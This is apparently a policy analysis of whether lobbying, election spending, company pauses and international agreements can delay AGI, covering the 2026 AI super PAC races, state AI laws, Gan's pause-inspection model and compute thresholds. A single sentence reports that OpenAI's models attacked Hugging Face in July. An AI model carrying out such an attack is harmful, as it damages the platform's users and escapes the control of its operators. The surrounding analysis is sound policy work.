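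In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Research for the next model also continued, which is why Lifland's forecast has a delay of only two or three days.

Outsiders never saw the original start date for pretraining, but there is some indirect evidence that it moved. In its October prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic already said that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing about the announcement, believes that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The six-week figure from November doesn't show that Anthropic extended the delay, since six weeks is also more than a month.

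But a moved date alone is not a delay in the sense used here. Large projects often miss their first start date, and pretraining might have slipped to December anyway because of late chips or unfinished data. A company could settle the question in future by giving its planned dates to an outside evaluator before deciding to pause anything. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees, and they could keep such a record.

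The 14-day rule, Anthropic's voluntary version of the waiting period, has a similar weakness. It exempts work on alignment, security and safety. The essay suggests that an evaluator could judge which work is exempt, but Tech Trenches notes that the essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of what the new model did. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Outsiders also could not detect a delay of a few days in Anthropic's releases.

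When one company pauses alone, its lead over the next company also limits how much the pause slows AI progress. If the leader stops for six weeks and its nearest rival is two weeks behind, the frontier stops advancing for two weeks at most. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right about Anthropic's position in the race, but the same closeness means that a pause delays the field less than it delays Anthropic.

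### Would a slowdown show?

Epoch AI's index shows no slowdown in 2026. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. Its September 2026 analysis found that the best score had risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, 17 points more than GPT-5 had scored thirteen months earlier, so progress was at least as fast as the trend.

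This is little evidence about the company pauses, because most of them came too late to affect the index. It covers released models, and a model that starts pretraining in January instead of November won't have a score until well into 2027. Other indices don't help yet. The top score on the index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis rose from 58 in late September to 65 in November, but the company changed its method in between.

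Even with more data, a pause of a few weeks would be too small to detect. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points, two weeks is about half a point, and the two or three days in Lifland's forecast would be a tenth of a point. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.2, which scored 152, is 149 to 157.

New records also arrive at irregular intervals. After OpenAI's o1 set a record in December 2024, the next record on the index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came 104 days later, and o3 followed after only 16 more. Nobody had announced a pause during the longer gap. If one company had held a model back for six weeks in that period, the line would have looked normal, and if a rival had released a better model in the meantime, the delay wouldn't have affected the best score.

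The index would fall by four points, roughly the distance from a score to the end of its range, only if every leading company lost about three and a half months of progress. The export controls may have set Chinese companies back that much, but no restriction has yet done this to the leading companies.

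## Does money change AI policy?

A funder who wants a restriction strong enough to slow the leading AI companies could pay lobbyists to talk to legislators, advocacy groups to draft bills, or advertisers to help friendly candidates win. Researchers have studied lobbying closely, though on issues other than AI.

### What lobbying buys

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated how much energy companies changed US law by lobbying Congress in 2007–2008. Kang tracked 538 separate policies through 445 bills, rather than following whole bills as most earlier researchers had, because a policy can fail in one bill and pass in another. For example, a tax credit for solar power failed as part of an energy bill and then became law as part of the bank bailout. Only 45 of the policies (8.4%) became law.

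Companies have to report their total lobbying spending, but not how much they spend on each policy. Kang inferred the missing figures from a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) each spend until another dollar would gain them less than a dollar. Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points on average, and by about 0.4 points at most.

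Opposing lobbies cancelled out about 20% of each other's effects when both sides were active. But even a group without opponents got little for its money:

| Spending by one unopposed group | Most it can add to a policy's chance | Most it can take away |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | 0.12 points |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | 0.40 points |
| $3 million | 0.050 points | 1.19 points |

Kang estimates that the effect of lobbying grows roughly with spending to the power of 0.29, so spending 3,000 times as much produces only about 10 times the effect. Lobbying was still profitable, with average returns of 137–152%, because a typical policy was worth over $500 million to a coalition.

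Suppose a funder spends $3 million lobbying for a rule that would delay AGI by 12 months. At the best rate in the table, this buys about four hours of expected delay, or one expected month per $500 million. Raising the rule's chances by 5 percentage points would take about $30 trillion, roughly what the US economy produces in a year. The formula isn't reliable that far outside the data, but a funder shouldn't expect a 5-point gain from ordinary lobbying alone.

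Kang warns against applying the results to other issues. The results also cover only what happens after a policy enters Congress, and lobbyists may have more influence over which policies get there. The model leaves out environmental groups, which resemble an AI safety funder more than coal companies do.

*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) found a much larger effect on a single bill. The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House in 2009 and failed in the Senate in 2010. Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on it, about 14% of all lobbying spending in those two years.

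Meng and Rode identified which companies stood to gain or lose by using a betting market on whether the bill would pass. If a company's share price tended to fall when the odds rose, investors expected the bill to hurt it. This avoided relying on what companies said about themselves. They then compared each company's stake with its spending and used a model of competing lobbies to estimate how lobbying affected the bill's chance of passing. According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, the two sides together lowered that chance from 55% to 42%.

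The expected losers had more effect than the expected winners, although the two groups spent similar amounts. Meng and Rode said the losers may have been better organised or better informed, but they couldn't tell from their data (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*).

The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Under Kang's formula, $350 million spent by one coalition against a bill with a 55% chance of passing would lower that chance by about 2.5 points, a fifth of what Meng and Rode found. Lobbying may matter more for a prominent bill whose fate is uncertain, or one of the models may be wrong. Neither study could observe the same bill with and without lobbying. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* also lists other common explanations for the climate bill's failure, including the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which cost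 the Democrats their 60-vote majority, and President Obama's decision to put health care first.

Meng and Rode suggest giving free permits to the companies most likely to oppose a climate bill. The equivalent for AI might be to limit research but leave companies free to serve their customers, which would give them less reason to fight the limit.

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) relied less on modelling in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They followed 98 issues for four years each and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional staff. About 60% of campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Defenders of existing policy had an advantage because they needed to stop a proposal only once, at any committee, vote or veto. When policy did change, the change tended to be large.

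This weak correlation doesn't show that money is useless. If each side raises more whenever the other does, both can spend effectively and leave the result unchanged. Money also gets a group into the contest, as a Cato Institute review points out.

No federal law limits how capable a model may be, so the industry defends the status quo when the question is whether to slow AI. Supporters of regulation defend it when the question is whether a federal law should override state AI laws. They can protect the state laws by blocking one bill in Congress, but they need to win at every stage to pass a waiting period.

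### The 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were the largest test so far of political money on AI. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, took opposing sides. Public First supports stricter regulation, and its donors include Amodei. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it is spent on elections.

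NDTV Profit reported these results a few days after the vote, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | over $63 million, by its own count | at least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

A tracker run by the writer Molly White has a lower total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The networks' own figures probably include other spending, such as the over $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

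Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't mean its money worked better, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. If 40 of its candidates had a 95% chance of winning without its help and the other 8 had a 40% chance, about 41 of the 48 would have won even if its money had no effect.

Public First's result is just as hard to interpret. If each of its 17 candidates had an even chance and the money made no difference, 10 or more would still win about 31% of the time. If the money raised each candidate's chance to 60%, we would expect about 10 winners. The result is consistent with both no effect and a 10-point effect, and nobody knows what the candidates' chances would have been without the money.

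Close races would be better evidence, but the networks mostly avoided them in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The biggest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. She lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points, but Democrats were winning across the country, so the money may still have narrowed her loss.

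A winner may also disagree with the donors who paid for the advertising. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported in Florida, later backed state AI regulations that its donors opposed. In Texas, the group paid for an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and didn't explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober may be grateful for the help, but his voters didn't choose him for his views on AI.

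### The Bores race

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assembly member and former software engineer who had been the lead sponsor of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. In November 2025, Leading the Future promised to spend millions of dollars against him, and three weeks later it raised the amount to at least $10 million. Bores argued in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that if the attack worked, politicians everywhere would avoid regulating AI.

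Reports of the spending differ, mainly because they count different groups at different times. AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) had $7.6 million against Bores shortly before the vote, and the final figure was just over $8 million. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* counts three groups on his side:

- over $13 million from Public First's network
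- $3.3 million from a group that the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen funded
- $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, whose backers include AI workers and people with links to effective altruism

That makes about $19 million for Bores and $27 million in all. Sledge's figure of $21.3 million is lower because it covers only the two main networks. After the midterms, NDTV Profit and Stan put Public First's share at $15 million, which would bring the total to about $29 million.

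None of these totals includes the $10 million or more that Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, spent supporting Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher. With his money included, outside groups spent about $18 million to defeat Bores and $19 million to elect him, so total spending was much more even than the AI money alone.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. But Leading the Future gained little from the result, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on new data centres. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser about to join OpenAI, who thought one could reasonably argue that the group should have backed Bores.

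Bores's allies said the attacks had drawn more attention to him and to the issue. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that favours regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Brad Carson, who helps run Public First, said the fight had made AI safety a more prominent issue.

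Bores's chance of winning on the betting market Kalshi rose from 10% in November to 31% on the eve of the primary, which gives this claim some support. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, so Bores's gain came from the other candidates. The attacks attracted both press coverage and most of the $19 million, and Bores was campaigning hard at the same time, so we can't separate the effects of the coverage, the money and the campaigning. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, pointed out that the people who made the claim also had a reason to present a defeat as progress.

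The race did change how Leading the Future's donors behaved. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't give again. A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. If politicians believe that, Public First's losing campaign may have made it safer for them to support regulation, though nobody has measured this effect.

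### What the state laws require

The laws that AI safety advocates have helped pass mostly require companies to disclose information. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and pay for yearly outside audits. Another clause could have caused a delay. It would have barred companies from releasing a model, or using it for anything except training and testing, if the model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. This might have stopped a company from using a dangerous model to build the next one.

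Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill as too broad and a threat to innovation (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't ban the release of any model.

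New York's RAISE Act lost a similar clause before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. According to *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026), companies have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The changes also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Leading the Future spent at least $8 million against Bores, eight times the new maximum fine for a first violation.

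| Bill | Outcome | Disclosure and audits | Limits on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Veto in 2024 | Safety plans and outside audits | No release, and little other use, if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 (California) | Law in 2025 | Published frameworks and incident reports | None |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text (New York) | Changed before it became law | Safety plans and incident reports | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
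| RAISE Act, final text | Law in December 2025 | Published frameworks and incident reports | None |

None of these bills would have capped compute or stopped a company from training a larger model. Neither of the two clauses that could have held back a dangerous model became law. These laws are evidence that advocates can win legislation, but not that they can win legislation that slows AI. The laws may still help indirectly, because incident reports give a government a better basis for stricter rules later.

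The midterm money can't have produced California's law either, because Public First didn't exist when Newsom signed SB 53. It was only weeks old when Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Advocates had contributed earlier and with less money. Encode, for example, co-sponsored SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, which in California means it helped propose the bills and campaigned for them. Scott Wiener, who wrote both, and Bores in New York were willing to spend years on the issue. Without them, another legislator might have introduced something similar, particularly since Janssen cites a poll with 84% support for the RAISE Act. But SB 1047 was the first state bill of its kind, which suggests that public support doesn't automatically lead to such bills.

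### Why did politics shift in 2026?

In November 2025, according to Politico, the Trump administration and the top AI companies largely agreed that the industry should face as few rules as possible. By June 2026, the White House had become more interested in regulating frontier models, and OpenAI supported mandatory federal reviews of them. A year after that consensus, candidates were winning elections on promises to restrain the industry. Advocates would like credit for these changes, but so much else happened that year that it's hard to say how much they deserve.

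Security incidents are a rival explanation. They probably increased public concern in the second half of the year, but the White House had begun to move before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Voters were also uneasy before the attack. Rogelberg cites an NBC poll from March in which 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. In the November exit poll, two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, but the questions differed, so concern may not have increased between the two polls.

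Anger about data centres can explain more of the election results. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats used the issue to beat Republicans in Texas and Ohio. But a voter who worries about electricity bills may not care how long Anthropic waits before using a new model for research. In another poll that Rogelberg cites, AI had gained the most importance of 39 issues but still ranked only 29th. Democrats also did well in general, and in such a year their candidates can win with almost any position on AI.

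The company leaders' calls for slower progress came too late to explain the change before July. They may have mattered more afterwards, because legislators can't easily dismiss a danger that the industry itself describes. But we can't fully separate these calls from political spending, since Amodei wrote the best-known one and also gave money to Public First.

I can't confidently assign percentages to these causes based on their timing. Advocacy probably affected the content of bills and the choice of a few candidates more than it affected public opinion, which shifted on issues that the super PACs' ads seldom covered.

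White called the AI groups' spending "a real experiment" in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), but it had no control group. A funder could create one next time by choosing 40 similar districts, advertising in a random 20 and surveying voters in all 40. That would measure the effect on opinion but not on federal law, because there is no second Congress to compare.

### Spending that provokes spending

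If returns to political spending diminish as steeply as Kang found for lobbying, Public First concentrated its money too much. With an exponent of 0.29, spending $13 million on one race has about a fifth of the effect of spending $1.3 million on each of ten similar races. Cook's guess of 0.2 for influence gives about a sixth. Neither exponent comes from elections, and races are rarely similar, but late advertising was probably a poor use of money in a Manhattan primary where tens of millions of dollars had already been spent. Public First also spent about $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI and narrowly won her primary in North Carolina. Her win doesn't prove that the money was decisive, but in a race that close, a small effect could have been.

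The Bores race also shows that spending can attract opponents. Leading the Future spent $8 million, and its opponents responded with more than twice as much. Supporters of regulation can provoke the same reaction. Kovacevich believes that investors created Leading the Future, with over $100 million, because Anthropic had been supporting AI laws. If he's right, advocates' early success made their later efforts more expensive.

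A funder should subtract the effect of opponents' response when estimating expected delay. In the earlier example, a $30 million grant raised the chance of a 12-month delay by 5 points, at $50 million per expected month. If opponents respond to the grant with spending that removes 4 of those points, the expected delay falls from 18 days to under 4, and the cost rises to $250 million per month. Opponents may not need to spend as much as the funder, because stopping a bill is easier than passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the midterms that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters will have to persuade some Republicans even after a good year for Democrats.

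Cook and Corlouer's model doesn't include this reaction. A funder who relied on the model would therefore overestimate the value of a large, visible campaign compared with quieter work, such as drafting bills and advising legislators, at least until the quieter work started to succeed.

Quieter work also suits the way policy tends to change. The Progressive Policy Institute, discussing Baumgartner and colleagues' results, describes opposing sides that block each other for years until policy suddenly shifts, at a time that even clever lobbyists can't predict. A funder who waits for that shift may find that nobody has a bill ready. When California's governor became willing to sign an AI safety law in 2025, Wiener and Encode had already spent a year learning what he would reject.

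## What could cancel a delay or reverse it?

A law can restrict the right input to AI development and still delay AGI only slightly. Developers in other countries may keep going. Chips may accumulate until the restriction ends, which could let developers catch up afterward. Cheaper training may let companies build AGI without breaking the rules. The campaign for the law may even bring AGI forward by drawing money and talent into AI.

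### If China doesn't slow down

President Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown, arguing that China would catch up. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". His former AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Both men assume that Chinese companies would not slow down if American ones did.

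ChinaTalk disputes this. It compares Chinese companies to cyclists drafting, or riding behind the leader to save energy. These companies learn from American models and proven methods, and they buy training data and practice tasks months later at a fraction of the original price. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy.

ChinaTalk also argues that each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so a company that gives up much of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. We can check this with the earlier rule that each doubling of the compute gap is worth 3.25 months. Suppose a US law cut American research compute fivefold. The American advantage would shrink from 16-fold, worth 13 months, to 3.2-fold, worth about 5.5 months. If Chinese companies recover half of that by copying, the lead falls from about 6.5 months to an uncomfortably short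 2.7. IFP's August figures (a 10-fold advantage, at 4.5 months per doubling) give nearly the same result.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the extreme case, in which the leader stops completely. The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by copying, which closes about 11% of the gap each month. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, so the follower slows down. If its own research runs at a constant speed, it draws level after:

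*T = ln(1 + u) / δ*

Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. In Gan's full model, which lets research speed up, the follower needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag.

This doesn't confirm ChinaTalk's argument, because Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project as an input. Gan then worked backwards to find that 81% of the follower's initial progress would have to come from copying, but nobody has measured that share.

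We can use Gan's equations to see how much it matters. Suppose the leader stops for good 18 months before it would have built AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which is somewhat beyond AGI. The follower catches up and then finishes alone:

| Follower's progress that comes from copying | Follower draws level after | Delay in finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12 months | 30 months |
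| 61% | 9.1 months | 19 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 13 months |
| none | 6 months | 6 months |

No US government is likely to stop for good, but the table shows the longest delay that restricting US companies alone could achieve. That delay is only the follower's original lag if there is no copying, and five times that lag if there is a lot.

Both arguments also require Chinese companies to stay short of chips, which looks likely for the next year or two. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad provide a third of the compute China can use to train frontier models. Since November, the US has required a licence to supply data centres that rent Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Each 10 percentage points of this rented compute that the rule stops would set China's frontier compute back by a little over a month by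 the end of 2028, so the rule would have to stop roughly half of it to gain the six months in the title. Exemptions and weak enforcement could reduce that share. If the developer Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, it might go from a major release every six months to less than one a year, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

In the long run, the controls give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that Alibaba is already training its next models on chips it designed itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. The argument from drafting is therefore much more reliable for a slowdown of a year or two than for one of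 ten.

Qian finds that the other advantages that might let China pull ahead are weak. For example, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but electricity can't make up for missing chips.

The least certain assumption is that China's effort wouldn't change. Gan fixes the follower's research programme in advance, and ChinaTalk's estimates start from the compute that Chinese companies have now. If the US slowed, the Chinese government might decide that the lead was within reach and spend far more. It might also slow down because it feared the same dangers, but The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* cites a CNN journalist who sees no sign of this.

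A slowdown can also reduce safety overall if a rival catches up. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It rises to 97% if the US sets a monthly limit on risk, and to 87% if it makes companies use older models for research. Both rules slow the leader mainly in the late stages, so the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous. A rule that limits capabilities research to 5% of compute throughout, and reserves 25% for safety, lowers the chance to 41%.

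This is in tension with the AI Futures Project's view that the late stages should be slowed most. However, Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, and that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the danger continues until both countries finish, the chance of catastrophe is 97–99% with or without the two rules that backfired.

### How long could a mutual pause hold?

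If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each has to worry that the other is secretly continuing. Gan's main result is that this worry grows over time, even if neither country cheats.

In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months during the pause. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips and reaches the leader's frozen position in less time. It needs 12 months if it starts on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time.

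Gan gives each outcome a value. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and cheating without a response is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country resumes development and the cheater gets only the 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

*p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5*

The chance of catching the cheater in time, p, has to be at least 32%. If inspections would uncover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the response window is w months, then p = 1 − e^(−mw), so m has to be at least 0.383 / w. A shorter window therefore requires more intensive inspections.

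These inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the average number of findings per month. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 / 27 = 0.056, or one finding every 18 months on average. At that rate, inspections deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months of the pause, the window is shorter than that, and inspections strict enough to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

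| Terms of the agreement | Window needed | Holds until |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's basic example | 6.9 months | month 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 months | month 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.4 months | month 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 3.4 months | month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | 13.8 months | never starts |

Matching safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's model, lowering the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8% raises the agreement's value from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries then have less reason to cheat and can accept more inspections.

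The 31.8 months with cheaper inspections is a different kind of limit. After that point, a cheater no longer has time to catch up before the example's 36-month pause ends. The agreement doesn't break down then, and it may well last the full 36 months.

Gan chose these values for illustration and says no evidence guides the most important ones, so a negotiator shouldn't plan around month 18.9. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust. It follows from growing compute, and it holds under every variation Gan tries that leaves the countries any window to begin with. The window is shorter between closer rivals. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the basic price of inspections the agreement could never start.

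Cheating may be less attractive than in Gan's example, because a follower can overtake a paused leader and still lose. In Gan's own calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but if the leader restarts as planned after 36 months, the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

Second, a government that takes the danger seriously may not want to cheat. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* compares AI development to a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does. In its example, a country that builds superintelligence alone runs a 50% risk of extinction, compared with 10% if both countries hold back. Gan assumes a 20% risk for a country that cheats. Raising that to 50% lowers the value of cheating in Gan's model from 3.2 to 1.7, below the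 2.5 for keeping the agreement. At any risk above about 34%, cheating is worth less than keeping the agreement, so inspections aren't needed to deter it, provided each government trusts that the other sees the risk the same way.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government talks as though it believes the risk is that large. Trump attributed the fears to "very negative forces", and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the September warnings "fearmongering". Funders could therefore do as much for an agreement by persuading officials that the danger is real as by funding better inspection technology.

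### Chips that build up during a pause

Growing compute also lets companies make up lost time after a pause. We can keep Gan's assumptions and suppose that a company is 18 months from finishing. Its research speed doubles every year as it adds chips. (Better models also speed up research, but they do so equally with or without a pause, so we can leave them out.)

If the company's speed is 1 today, the work it would do in the next 18 months is proportional to 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83. Now suppose it pauses for 12 months but keeps adding chips. When it restarts, it has four times as many chips and works at speed 2. It finishes T months later, where:

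*2 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 1.83*

This gives T = 11.2. The company finishes in month 23.2 instead of month 18, so a 12-month pause delays it by only 5.2 months.

If the law also stops it from adding chips during the pause, the company restarts at speed 1 and needs the full 18 months. It finishes in month 30, and the delay is 12 months. The table includes a middle case in which the law halves hardware growth during the pause:

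| Length of pause | Delay if chips double every 6 months | Delay if they double every 12 months | Delay with no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 8.4 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 12.5 months | 17.2 months | 24 months |
| 36 months | 21.6 months | 26.6 months | 36 months |

The last column is too optimistic because more than chips can build up during a pause. The AI Futures Project points out that companies could generate training data during that time, and that engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. If this preparation saved two months of work, a 12-month pause without new chips would cause a 10-month delay. Manufacturers could also stockpile chips and deliver them all when the pause ended, so a cap has to cover production or spread out the deliveries.

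An international cap on hardware would also stop the response window in Gan's model from shrinking, because a country that cheated late would have no more chips than one that cheated early. A funder who wants a long pause should therefore treat the cap as essential.

Companies may buy fewer chips if they can't train new models, which would reduce the overhang. Gan's model doesn't allow for this because it fixes hardware growth. But the effect depends on the type of pause. The simplest version on the AI Futures Project's list would make companies use all their compute to serve customers, so they would keep earning money and might keep buying chips. The revenue would probably make the pause easier for the industry to accept, but any further chip purchases would make the overhang worse.

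Even if companies later regain much of the lost time, a pause can still help because safety researchers can keep working during it and use what they learn afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, even though companies regain more than half of the time. This result depends entirely on the assumption that safety research is quite productive before the most capable systems exist. Progress could also be very fast after a pause. If hardware keeps growing during a 36-month pause, the last 18 months' worth of progress takes only 3.6 months, which leaves governments and safety teams little time to react to anything unexpected.

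### Cheaper training

A fixed compute limit also loses its effect as training gets cheaper. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI later. He considers an agreement that bans training above a compute threshold and moves all large chip clusters into monitored data centres.

The rate used earlier, a threefold fall in compute needs each year, is at the low end of the estimates he cites, which go up to 60-fold. The cap in the earlier example, set at a hundredth of the compute a dangerous system needs, would last 4.2 years at the low rate but only 13 or 14 months at the high one.

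The government can lower the threshold as training requires fewer chips, but then it has to monitor smaller clusters. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 10,000 chips today. At the low rate, about 120 chips would be enough four years from now. At the high rate, three chips would be enough two years from now, and inspectors have no realistic way to find every group of three chips. Companies might also learn to split one training run across many small, legal clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but he expects that skilled developers could get around the traffic checks.

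The problem becomes harder once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary hard drive, and no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. If the model can do AI research, it can help find algorithms that make the threshold useless. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before such models exist.

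A strict limit on compute would slow some of this erosion, but Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He suggests tracking the leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. There are few enough of them that a secret programme would have trouble hiring several unnoticed, but this safeguard will stop working when AI can do the research.

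His argument counts against laws with a fixed threshold, though a threshold that works for two years may still cause a real delay. A funder could get more delay by paying for an agency that can measure algorithmic progress and adjust the limit than by fighting for a slightly lower limit at the start. New chips are easier to track than chips already sold because a handful of factories make nearly all of them, so a government that starts counting now keeps more options than one that waits.

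### Do warnings speed AI up?

Some of the people who worried most about AGI went on to found companies that are trying to build it. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who wanted to put more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic. Critics conclude that warnings about AGI helped create two of the companies now closest to building it.

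Altman made a similar claim in 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AGI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate it. He said Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind find funding, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he co-founded OpenAI and knows what led to that decision.

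It is hard to know how AI would have developed without OpenAI and Anthropic. Google already owned DeepMind by 2015, and Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017 while working on translation, not because of any warning about AGI. Large language models would probably have arrived without OpenAI, perhaps a year or more later, but nobody has a good estimate of how much later. Anthropic's effect is even less clear, because many of its founders would otherwise have continued the same kind of work at OpenAI.

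What the early warnings recommended also matters. Grace distinguishes preventing a dangerous machine from building a safe one first, and says that people worried about extinction from AI historically dismissed the idea of slowing it down. The founding of OpenAI is therefore evidence that warnings can backfire when they tell ambitious people that AGI is coming and that it matters who builds it first. It is much weaker evidence that campaigns for a legal limit can backfire.

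Warnings could also alert governments to the power of AGI, and a government could just as well try to get there first as slow AI down. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes a common hope in the safety community that the US government will "wake up" to the danger and realise that it has to slow AI down. Some warnings instead encourage governments to race. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* urges democracies to secure a commanding lead over China and to adopt AI faster. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of asserting such views without evidence. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he also called for keeping China behind, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed his essay as a "Cold War playbook".

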